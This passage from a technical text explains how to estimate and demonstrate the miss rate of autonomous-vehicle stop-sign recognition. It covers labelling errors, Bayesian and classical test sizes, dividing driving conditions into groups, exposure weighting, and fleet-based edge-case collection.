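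Reviewers can use later observations to judge an earlier decision, since a sign that is a blur at 80 metres becomes legible at 15. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this method in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They require the assessor to fix the rule for judging beforehand, and the rule must not depend on the software's own score.

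They also point out that an intervention changes the later observations. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if a test driver brakes for a stop sign before the software reports it, the slower car needs less distance to stop, so a late recognition may look early enough. Reviewers then have to work out how fast the car would have been going if the driver had not braked. Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on a model and may be inconclusive, and their own calculations leave out uncertainty in the labels.

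Reviewing only the disagreements between the labeller and the system does not catch signs that both overlook. Signs that are hard for cameras are often hard for people looking at camera images, so the two are likely to overlook some of the same signs. If the labeller overlooks half of the signs that the system misses, only five of the 10 misses are counted, and a system that misses 1 in 10,000 signs appears to miss 1 in 20,000. Unrelated errors would matter much less, because a labeller who overlooks 0.5% of signs at random would overlook at least one of the 10 in only about 5% of such tests.

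The tester can look for signs that both overlooked by using a better source, such as the road authority's list of signs or a slow survey on foot. But this audit also needs a large sample. If the tester checks 3,000 encounters and finds no such sign, that shows only that these signs make up less than 1 in 1,000, a limit ten times looser than the target for misses.

### Estimating errors without a reference

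Another approach needs no perfect reference. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane-keeping assistance in production cars, describes a method from medicine for cases where doctors have several imperfect tests for a disease but no certain one. The analyst treats the truth as unknown and infers how often each test is right from the pattern of agreement between them.

A simplified version for stop signs needs only two recognisers and no labelling. Suppose a lidar-based recogniser finds 50,000 signs, all of them real, and the camera system misses five of them. If the two make unrelated errors, the signs the lidar found are a fair sample of all signs for measuring the camera's miss rate, which is about 1 in 10,000.

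The method's weakness is that it assumes errors are unrelated. Fog impairs cameras and lidar together, so the signs that both miss are never counted. *Silence Is Not Assurance* notes that statisticians have extended the method to related errors, but the analyst then has to choose the form of that relationship. For a target as strict as 1 in 10,000, a small error in that choice could affect the result more than all the data. The method is more useful for finding recordings that people should check than for certifying a miss rate.

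### The limits of testing alone

A test of 30,000 varied encounters is feasible, but a requirement can easily be too strict for any test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

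They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to find.

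Recognising a stop sign is much less demanding. At 30 mph and one sign per mile, a car encounters 30 signs an hour, so the illustrative target allows 0.003 misses an hour. Butler and Finelli classify anything above 0.001 failures an hour as low reliability. They also accept that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs, provided the test can run much faster than real use. Recorded encounters allow this to some extent, because a computer can replay a month of driving and skip the hours between signs. But reviewers still have to judge each answer, which takes time.

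Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the other direction, by asking what a perfect record predicts. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

The chance of a second perfect period as long as the first is therefore one half. The same applies if we count encounters instead of hours, so a system that has just recognised 30,000 stop signs in a row has an even chance of missing at least one of the next 30,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 30 stop signs a day would have 30,000 encounters in one day.

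Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to whole cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse.

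Fleets have since grown, and Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, which is far more than 3.9 million but less than 275 million. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the RAND assumption of 100 cars silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND study concerns the decision to allow mass use. That decision would be made long before 100,000 cars had driven for 14 years.

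Strigini agreed that the assumption behind all these calculations, that neither the car nor its use changes, is normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful because they represent the best case. If a company has too little evidence to support a claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too strong.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before a road test, engineers already know something about the system from design reviews, simulations and trials of earlier versions. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor uses this knowledge to state how probable each possible miss rate is. These probabilities are called the prior. The assessor then updates them with the test results and calculates the probability that the system meets its target.

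A full prior assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for that much detail. When the test produces few misses or none, the details that the assessor made up can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal and the lowest failure rate any real system could have. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

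For a test without misses, that worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the miss rate is exactly at the goal, g, or it is just over the limit, p. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, the confidence after n encounters is:

**θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

Suppose the engineers aimed for 1 miss in 100,000, the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, and the claim to prove is that the system misses no more than the illustrative 1 in 10,000. The odds in the system's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A system that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 92% chance of recognising 8,300 signs in a row, while one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 44% chance. A perfect run therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which raises them to about 19 to 1.

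| Prior confidence in the goal of 1 in 100,000 | Encounters without a miss needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| No prior: classical calculation | 29,956 |

A strong prior shortens the test by almost three quarters, while a weak one nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the RAND question about deaths. The 275 million miles fell to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10%. The last row of the table uses a different meaning of confidence, so its amount of testing can be compared with the other rows, but its result is not equivalent to theirs.

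The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered one common justification, that the same development process has worked before. If we start with no opinion about the process, then after n successes in n projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need a record of eight similar recognition systems, all of which met their goals. They warned that even then the new product may differ in some way that matters.

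Zhao and colleagues had a better justification for confidence in the car as a whole, because their example relies on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. A neural network that recognises stop signs has no comparable justification. An assessor who is 90% sure of it before the test should be able to cite something more specific than the developers' experience.

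The assessor can also never use this method to claim a miss rate better than the engineering goal, however many signs the system recognises. If the assessor sets the floor at 1 miss in a million, one miss raises the requirement in the 90% row from 8,300 encounters to about 54,000, more than the 47,400 of the classical calculation. This is because, after a miss, the worst prior places a good system at the floor, where a miss would be extremely unlikely, so seeing one counts heavily against the system being good.

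Salako and Muhammad found an even harsher result when an assessor counts misses and false alarms separately but sets a floor only for their total. One failure then reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Confidence can recover if each kind of failure has its own floor. Merging the two counts removes the problem from the calculation, but they show that this can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A test log should therefore record the kind of each failure.

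### After a software update

A company may need months to collect 30,000 encounters with different signs but only a week to produce new software. Strictly, the old results then describe a program that is no longer in the car. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it might be. They thought confidence in a repair could come only from running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The case for restarting the test is stronger with a retrained neural network, because retraining changes its behaviour on all signs, not only the ones it used to miss.

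Starting from zero after every update would also be wasteful if the change was small and the old version was good. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this situation by having the assessor also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version in the stop-sign example has completed its 8,300 encounters without a miss. The table shows how many encounters the new version then needs to support the same claim.

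| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 2,400 |
| 90% | about 14,600 |
| 80% | about 21,900 |

At 80%, even with the old evidence, the new version needs a longer test than the 8,300 encounters the old version needed from scratch. The comparison is slightly unfair because the old version's test relied on 90% confidence that it met its engineering goal, which the assessor has replaced with the weaker claim that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the 90% confidence also applies directly to the new version, the assessor should say so and use it.

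As the old version drives further without a failure, the new version needs fewer encounters, but only up to a point. Beyond that point the number rises again, because the worst prior allows for the possibility that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is merely ordinary.

For recognition, a more practical way to carry evidence over is to keep the recordings and their corrected labels, and run the new software on all of them. The labels stay correct whatever the software does, so the company doesn't have to repeat most of the expensive work of recording and labelling. This fails if the company fits different cameras, because the old recordings no longer resemble what the new software will receive. The recordings may also become less representative if the new software makes the car brake earlier or later, since that changes how the car approaches a sign.

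Reusing the same recordings also makes the test less reliable. Engineers fix the misses found in the last version, so the score improves faster than performance on the road. Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is exactly at the limit, and 20 such versions have unrelated misses, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company can keep a set of recordings away from the engineers and run only the release candidate on it, but each new attempt after a failure weakens that protection. The company will therefore need a steady supply of signs that haven't been used with any earlier version.

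## Dividing up the driving conditions and reporting each part

If one encounter in a thousand takes place in fog at dusk, a test of 30,000 varied encounters will include about 30 of them. Even if the system recognises all 30 signs, its miss rate in fog at dusk could still be almost 10%. To make a claim about those conditions, the tester has to divide the operational design domain into condition groups before the test and then count encounters and misses in each.

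### Turning the domain into a list

Standards bodies publish checklists of driving conditions. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification also known as PAS 1883, has three main branches, which are scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, has the same three. BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. PAS 1883 is still a useful example of how finely a checklist can divide conditions.

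| Condition | Divisions in the 2020 specification | What a stop-sign test has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Light (under 2.5 mm an hour), moderate (to 7.6), heavy (to 50), violent (to 100), cloudburst | Water on the camera lens |
| Snow | Visibility over 1 km, 0.5 to 1 km, under 0.5 km | Snow stuck to the sign |
| Fog | Visibility in metres, without fixed bands | Bands that fit the stopping distance |
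| Light | Day (over 2,000 lux), night (under 1 lux), low light between them; height and direction of the sun | The car's own headlights |
| Signs | Purpose, fixed or variable, permanent or temporary | Faded, tilted and hand-held signs, and stop arms on buses |
| Plants | One entry among roadside structures | How much of the sign they hide, and from what distance |

A company that names a broad condition must also cover every narrower condition listed under it. If its definition says "rain" without a limit, BSI requires the car to cope with cloudbursts too.

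A hazard analysis helps to decide which driving conditions matter. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) did one for a self-parking car. They started from a collision with a pedestrian, traced its possible causes backwards through a fault tree, and kept the measurable conditions at the ends of the branches. For a stop sign, the same method would lead from a car crossing the line to an unrecognised sign, and from there to fog, low sun or a hedge hiding the sign.

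The tester still has to choose the boundaries. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divided fog at visibilities of 60, 244, 805 and 1,610 metres. A car that brakes gently from 60 mph on a dry road needs 147 metres to stop, so their band from 60 to 244 metres would mix encounters where the sign becomes visible in time to stop with encounters where it doesn't. A stop-sign test needs a boundary near the stopping distance for each speed.

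They also used a program to learn boundaries from simulated drives. In the units given in their table, one learned rule permits driving at more than 57 km/h in rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km, but forbids it when visibility is better. The rule probably reflects which drives they happened to simulate. An engineer should check learned boundaries before using them to define a group.

ISO distinguishes the design domain, the conditions a company designed the car for, from the target domain, the real conditions where the car will operate. If the target city has freezing fog and the design domain does not include it, the car needs a safe way to stop driving when the fog appears. ISO also requires comparing the tests with the design domain to find out how much of it they cover.

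### How the number of groups grows

If the tester divides each of five weather and light factors into three levels and adds four degrees of obstruction, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 972 groups, the number of combinations that Vassilev and colleagues simulated.

Showing a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in one group takes 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. Doing so for all 972 groups takes about 2.9 million encounters, even though the limit in each group is ten times looser than the illustrative target for the whole domain. Ten cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day would need eight years to collect them, even if conditions such as weather were spread evenly across the groups. A group that accounts for one encounter in 100,000 would reach 2,995 only after about 300 million encounters of ordinary driving.

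A good system would also fail this test. If it missed 1 sign in 10,000 in every group, it would have a 26% chance of missing at least one sign in any given group, so it would fail in about 250 of the 972 groups.

### Testing fewer groups

The table compares the full grid with some shorter plans. Each is designed to show a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in every group it keeps.

| Plan | Groups | Encounters, all without a miss | What stays untested |
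|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 972 | 2.9 million | Conditions outside the grid |
| Every pair of levels at least once | 12 to 18 | 36,000 to 54,000 | At least 954 of the full combinations |
| One grid for weather and light, another for obstruction | 247 | 740,000 | Half-hidden signs in bad weather |
| Ten groups by expected difficulty | 10 | 30,000 | Weak spots inside a group |

The pairwise plan comes from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combination coverage as the share of possible combinations of a chosen size, such as pairs or triples, that occur in a set of tests. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposes the pairwise version for the data used to train driving networks. Here is a small example with three levels each of light, weather and obstruction. Each cell is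 one test and describes the view of the sign.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Open view | Slightly hidden | Half hidden |
| Dusk | Slightly hidden | Half hidden | Open view |
| Night | Half hidden | Open view | Slightly hidden |

These nine tests include all 27 pairs of levels, but only nine of the 27 full combinations. Any two of fog, dusk and a half-hidden sign occur together in some test, but no test has all three, so a system that fails only on half-hidden signs in fog at dusk would pass. Testing every triple would expose this failure, but in the grid of 972 that takes at least 36 groups, and combinations of four conditions could still go untested.

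The argument for testing only small combinations of conditions is based on experience with ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. But ordinary software usually gives the same result each time it receives the same combination of settings, so one test of each may be enough. A neural network may detect one stop sign and miss another in the same fog, because the two images differ. A detector that misses one foggy sign in ten will probably pass a single foggy test, which is why the plans above require thousands of encounters per group.

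A pass rate from such a test also doesn't estimate how often the system succeeds on the road, because the test set gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in traffic. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compared test sets covering all pairs, triples and groups of four with the quality figures for an object detector. It concluded that this kind of testing will never reproduce the developer's figures. One simple experiment can't prove that, but the difference in weighting is a good reason to expect a mismatch.

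Expert knowledge can also limit the combinations of conditions to test. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a method that does this, and a lane-detection study that ranked the factors and combined only the most important ones. If the experts rank the factors incorrectly, important combinations can go untested.

Situation coverage measures how much of a grid of real-world circumstances the tests have reached. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 22 things that can degrade a camera image. It sorts them into five types and builds a separate grid for each. The grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, or 252 in total, whereas one joint grid would have about 81 million. However, the separate grids leave out combinations of different types, such as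 a scratched lens in low light. This is a position paper without an experiment, so it doesn't show how many failures lie in those combinations.

Shahbeigi and colleagues use the cells to write requirements rather than tests. In their example, the system must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead under the conditions in one row of the grid. The same format works for stop signs, and it prevents a company from presenting a clean-lens result as if it applied to a dirty lens.

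Grouping by expected difficulty gives the shortest plan in the table, but it depends most on judgement. Suppose the tester merges 100 equally common combinations into one "hard" group and sees no misses in 2,995 encounters, about 30 per combination. The system could miss one sign in ten in one combination and none in the other 99, and the group's overall miss rate would still be at the limit of 1 in 1,000.

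Expectations about difficulty can also be wrong. Lazar and colleagues found their lowest failure rate at night, although their night-time labels were less trustworthy. A tester can use expected difficulty to decide where to drive more, but should still record the detailed conditions of each encounter so that someone can regroup the results later.

### A separate estimate for each group

Herd and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, designed CUBICS to keep a running estimate for every group. The method is Bayesian, with a weak prior equivalent to one success and one failure. After r successes and s failures in a group:

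**estimated success rate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)**

**uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)**

A group without data starts with an estimate of 50% and an uncertainty of 1. Each result changes only the group in which it occurred. If the conditions are unclear, the method splits the result between the groups. For example, if there is an 80% chance that an encounter took place in fog, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in fog and 0.2 to the failures outside it.

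Herd and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated results from eight groups with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for rare groups. The simulation met the calculation's main assumption, that each group has a constant failure rate, so the results confirm that the calculation works when that assumption holds.

They then trained a standard detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. The test used 10,000 images, which they sorted by weather and time of day. They report detailed results for people but not for traffic signs, and they count each person in each image rather than each encounter. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

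| Conditions | People found | People present | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not describe fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector's recall could be anything from about 8% to 45% because the data include only 22 people. The prior raises the CUBICS estimate slightly, from 22.7% to 25%. The true interval may be wider, because the calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and several of them may have appeared in the same image.

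Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where recall is low and the estimate is certain, and collecting more data where recall seems adequate but the estimate is uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second category. That is too lenient, because even the top of the interval is 20 points below the average. More data would show how bad the detector is there, but the existing data already suggest that it is worse than average. They also mention not letting the car drive in those conditions, which would be safer in the meantime.

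Wrongly labelled conditions make a weak group look better. Herd and colleagues showed this by moving up to half of the clear-day results into snowy nights and into fog at dawn. Both groups' estimates rose, and the estimate for fog was much more sensitive because that group had so few results. Moving 1% of the clear-day results into the fog group would add about 42 people, of whom the detector found about 27, and recall in fog would appear to rise from 23% to about 50%.

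They conclude that such errors mostly make the groups look more alike and do not create false certainty. This still undermines a safety claim, because it hides the group that needs attention. Someone should check the condition labels in rare groups by hand, which is practical because those groups are small.

With a target as strict as the one for stop signs, the report on each group should give the 95% upper limit on the miss rate instead of the estimated rate, along with the numbers of encounters and misses. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the formula gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000, but the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

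### Weighting the groups by exposure

To combine the groups into one figure, the tester multiplies each group's miss rate by its exposure, the share of real encounters that fall in it, and adds up the results:

**overall miss rate = sum of (exposure × miss rate) over all groups**

In the BDD100K study, the weighted recall for people was identical to the pooled recall because Herd and colleagues took the exposures from the same images. The weighted result had 21 times as much uncertainty because it accounted for how little data some groups had. The average changes only when the exposures come from the place where the car will drive. The next table applies invented miss rates for one system to two invented sets of exposures.

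| Conditions | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Exposure, inland city in summer | Exposure, coastal city in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no fog | 0.2 | 70% | 50% |
| Darkness, no fog | 1 | 29.5% | 47% |
| Fog | 40 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Overall misses per 10,000** | | **0.6** | **1.8** |

The same software meets the illustrative target of 1 in 10,000 in the inland city, but in the coastal city it misses almost twice as many signs as the target allows. A company expanding to a new city can keep its results for each group if the signs and roads are similar, but it must measure the exposures again. A yearly average can also hide a foggy month that is far over the limit.

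The tester should also count how often conditions occur together. In its general form, CUBICS calculates the exposure of a combination by multiplying the shares of encounters that fall in each condition, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If 1% of encounters are in fog and 10% are at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.1% for the combination. But if half of the fog encounters are at dawn or dusk, the real exposure is 0.5%, five times as much.

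Exposure weighting can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a company uses 20 groups, none with more than 10% of encounters, and the system recognises 2,995 signs in each group without a miss. Each group's miss rate is then at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The limit on the overall rate is stricter because, even in the worst case, where all misses occur in the most common group, the overall rate is at most 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The company has met the illustrative target and set a limit on every group's miss rate with about 60,000 encounters, twice as many as it would need to test the overall rate alone. The calculation requires trustworthy exposures and independent encounters, and it does not measure differences within the 20 groups.

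### What the grid leaves out

Conditions vary even within a narrow group. BSI suggests measuring fog by the distance over which it reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Consider the band from 60 to 244 metres and a sign 43 metres away, which is the stopping distance for gentle braking from 30 mph. The light that reaches the camera directly from the sign ranges from about 12% of its clear-air level at the lower end of the band to about 59% at the upper end. If most of the test encounters took place near the upper end, a good result would be little evidence of good performance near the lower end, where the fog is thicker.

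Rain is harder to assign to a group because it can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A weather station's hourly average may put a cloudburst in the "moderate" group. BSI's newer guide therefore includes detailed examples of how to describe rain over time and distance. For a stop-sign test, a rain sensor on the car would be more useful than the nearest station.

Factors nobody listed are a bigger problem. A tester can fill all 972 groups with new, clean signs and never find out that the system misses faded ones. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition of a design domain covers everything that occurs in the target domain. The 2020 specification lets users add conditions, but only those they think of. Herd and colleagues point out that their weighted result also doesn't account for situations outside the list, however small its stated uncertainty.

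In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose deriving the operating conditions from recorded data. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, such as speed or altitude. Each point has a zone of influence that fades with distance and is wider where other points are close. A new state falls within the operating conditions if the combined influence at its location exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using held-back records, so that about 10% of genuine states fall outside. If they know certain states do not belong, they shrink the nearby zones until those states are excluded.

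This can reveal relationships that an expert's list of separate ranges would miss, such as a combination of speed and visibility that never occurs. In one test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the data. A simple outline drawn around the remaining points wrongly included 55% of test points from that region, compared with 4% for their method.

The method was tested on artificial data and on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, but not on cars. For the aircraft systems, more than 99% of the test states it accepted were inside the known domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the states inside the domain for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the domain. A company could use such gaps to find combinations of fog, darkness and speed that its test cars have not yet recorded. It could not find missing cases of faded signs this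 way unless someone had already measured fading. It also could not use the result to estimate exposure to each condition, because the method merges near-identical records before drawing the boundary.

Christensen and colleagues also warn that the derived domain shows where data are dense, which does not mean that operation is safe there. If a company's cars had often driven through thick fog, the method would include thick fog in the domain even if the cars had missed every stop sign there.

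## Finding edge cases and sampling them without bias

In 2020, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, gave talks explaining that many stop signs differ from the one in the driving manual. Some of his examples were half hidden by foliage. Others were not mounted on posts, or did not require every driver to stop. Others, such as signs on school buses, on swinging gates or held by road workers, applied only some of the time. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2020) summarised one of the talks and doubted that its readers could have guessed all these cases in advance.

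Some edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving safety, gives two examples in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole that isn't fixed, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman also asks how a car would interpret a stop sign printed on a student's backpack.

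Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. Others reserve the term for rare situations, and Tech Brew (2026) notes that robotaxis' trouble with school buses often doesn't qualify, because it is relatively common. The difference matters for testing because a few weeks of ordinary driving will turn up a common situation that the training data lacked, but finding a rare one requires a deliberate search.

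### Tesla's collection loop

Tesla noticed the partly hidden stop signs because the boxes its software drew around them flickered. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a report on Karpathy's February 2020 talk, the engineers used the images they already had to train a detector for these signs. They sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images, received tens of thousands, and retrained the main software on them.

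By 2021, this had become a routine. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* both describe the talk in which Karpathy explained it:

1. Engineers install a new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, so that it runs and produces output but does not control the car.
2. Software compares the output with that of the older network, the radar and the driver's own behaviour.
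3. Triggers, which are rules for spotting clips of interest, select what the car sends back.
4. Large networks label the clips at Tesla. They are too slow for a car, but they can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. People then check and correct the labels.
5. Engineers turn wrong predictions into regression tests, which show whether a later version repeats an old mistake.
6. They add similar examples to the training data, retrain the network and start again.

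Tesla ran this loop seven times for the system that Karpathy presented, and ended with a million ten-second clips. It used 221 triggers, which took four months to develop. One fired when the camera and the radar disagreed. A useful trigger for stop signs would fire when a driver stops at a junction where the network has reported no sign, but it would miss signs that the driver also overlooked.

A trigger can also be a small classifier. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes one that takes its input from a middle layer of the driving network. The car already computes that layer's output to drive, so the classifier adds little computation. Engineers might train it on a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to the fleet without changing the driving software. If its score for an image passes a threshold, the car keeps the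 image. Further conditions can apply, such as a limit of one upload every 30 minutes.

These details make the collection efficient but biased. With that limit, a street with ten hidden signs may yield one image. The classifier selects things that resemble its first examples. It also depends on the driving network's intermediate results, so if low sun has removed every trace of a sign from them, the classifier can't detect it. The number of clips returned therefore doesn't measure how common hidden signs are or how often the system misses them.

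Drawing on Karpathy's account, the blogger phucnsp (2020) reported in *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* that Tesla divided its stop-sign test set into problems such as heavy rain or snow, heavy obstruction and tilted signs, and tracked each one separately.

### Automating the search

Somebody at the 2021 talk asked whether software could write the triggers. Karpathy thought this would be very hard, because a person has to realise that a situation such as driving out of a tunnel is challenging before anyone can look for examples of it.

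Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, claims to have automated this step. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents Meteor, a group of AI agents that search millions of hours of recorded driving for failures. When Meteor finds one, it proposes a cause, for example that the network gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. It then searches the archive for other scenes where the network should fail if that explanation is correct. The search uses a vision-language model, which represents pictures and text in a common form, so a phrase such as "stop sign behind branches" can retrieve unlabelled clips. If the new examples confirm the weakness, Meteor selects some for training. A companion tool, Genario, produces simulated variations.

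This is Mobileye's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for how many failures Meteor found, how many of its explanations were wrong, or how many failures it overlooked in recordings that people had also checked. Meteor is also designed to find failures that recur and to ignore "black swans", combinations so unusual that nobody can train for them. That is sensible for deciding what to train on, but a miss rate has to include black swans too.

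### From hard cases to a miss rate on the road

A collection of hard cases can show whether version 12 handles hidden signs better than version 11, but not how often either version misses signs on the road, because the developer decided how many hard cases to include.

Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard and the system misses 5% of them, while it misses 1 in 10,000 of the others. Then:

**overall miss rate = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000**

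The hard 1% of cases causes about 83% of the misses. If half of the test set consists of hard cases, the system misses 2.5% of the signs, about 42 times its miss rate on the road. If the test set has no hard cases, the system appears to meet the illustrative target of 1 miss in 10,000 signs, although its miss rate on the road is about six times that.

The tester can correct for the mixture by giving each test encounter a weight:

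**weight = share of real encounters ÷ share of test encounters**

In a test with 10,000 hard encounters and 10,000 others, each hard encounter has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The system should miss about 500 of the hard signs and one of the others. The weighted number of misses is 500 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 = 11.98, which divided by 20,000 is again about 6 in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance weighting. With two kinds of encounter, it is the same calculation as weighting condition groups by exposure, but it also works when every test encounter has its own probability of selection.

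This extra work makes the estimate of the overall miss rate more precise. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing may use almost all its tests on safe, uninformative cases. The table shows the typical error with 20,000 encounters in the example, defined as one standard deviation of the estimated overall miss rate, as a percentage of the true rate.

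| Plan | Hard encounters | Other encounters | Expected misses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 200 | 19,800 | 12 | 29% |
| Half and half | 10,000 | 10,000 | 501 | 17% |
| Most precise split | 3,600 | 16,400 | 182 | 14% |

Hard cases account for five-sixths of the misses, but they make up less than a fifth of the test in the most precise plan. A few thousand hard encounters are enough to estimate their miss rate well. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about ordinary signs, where one miss more or less changes the result. A developer who wants failures to learn from would instead test only hard cases.

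A weighted miss rate is only as accurate as the shares used to weight it. If 2% of encounters are hard rather than the assumed 1%, the true miss rate is 11 in 10,000, and more testing on hard cases would not reveal the mistake. The shares have to come from a random sample of driving. A sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about 100 hard ones, enough to estimate their share to within about a fifth of its value.

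The method also becomes unreliable if the tester adjusts many conditions at once. Suppose ten unrelated conditions, such as fog, a bent post and a dirty lens, each occur in 10% of real encounters, and a test raises each to 50%. Encounters with none of the ten make up 35% of real driving but only 1 in 1,024 of the tests. A run of 20,000 tests would include about 20 of them, each with a weight of 357, so one miss among those 20 would dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which they say is why most tests of this type cover only short scenes with few road users. A stop-sign tester should use a handful of broad groups and sample at random within each.

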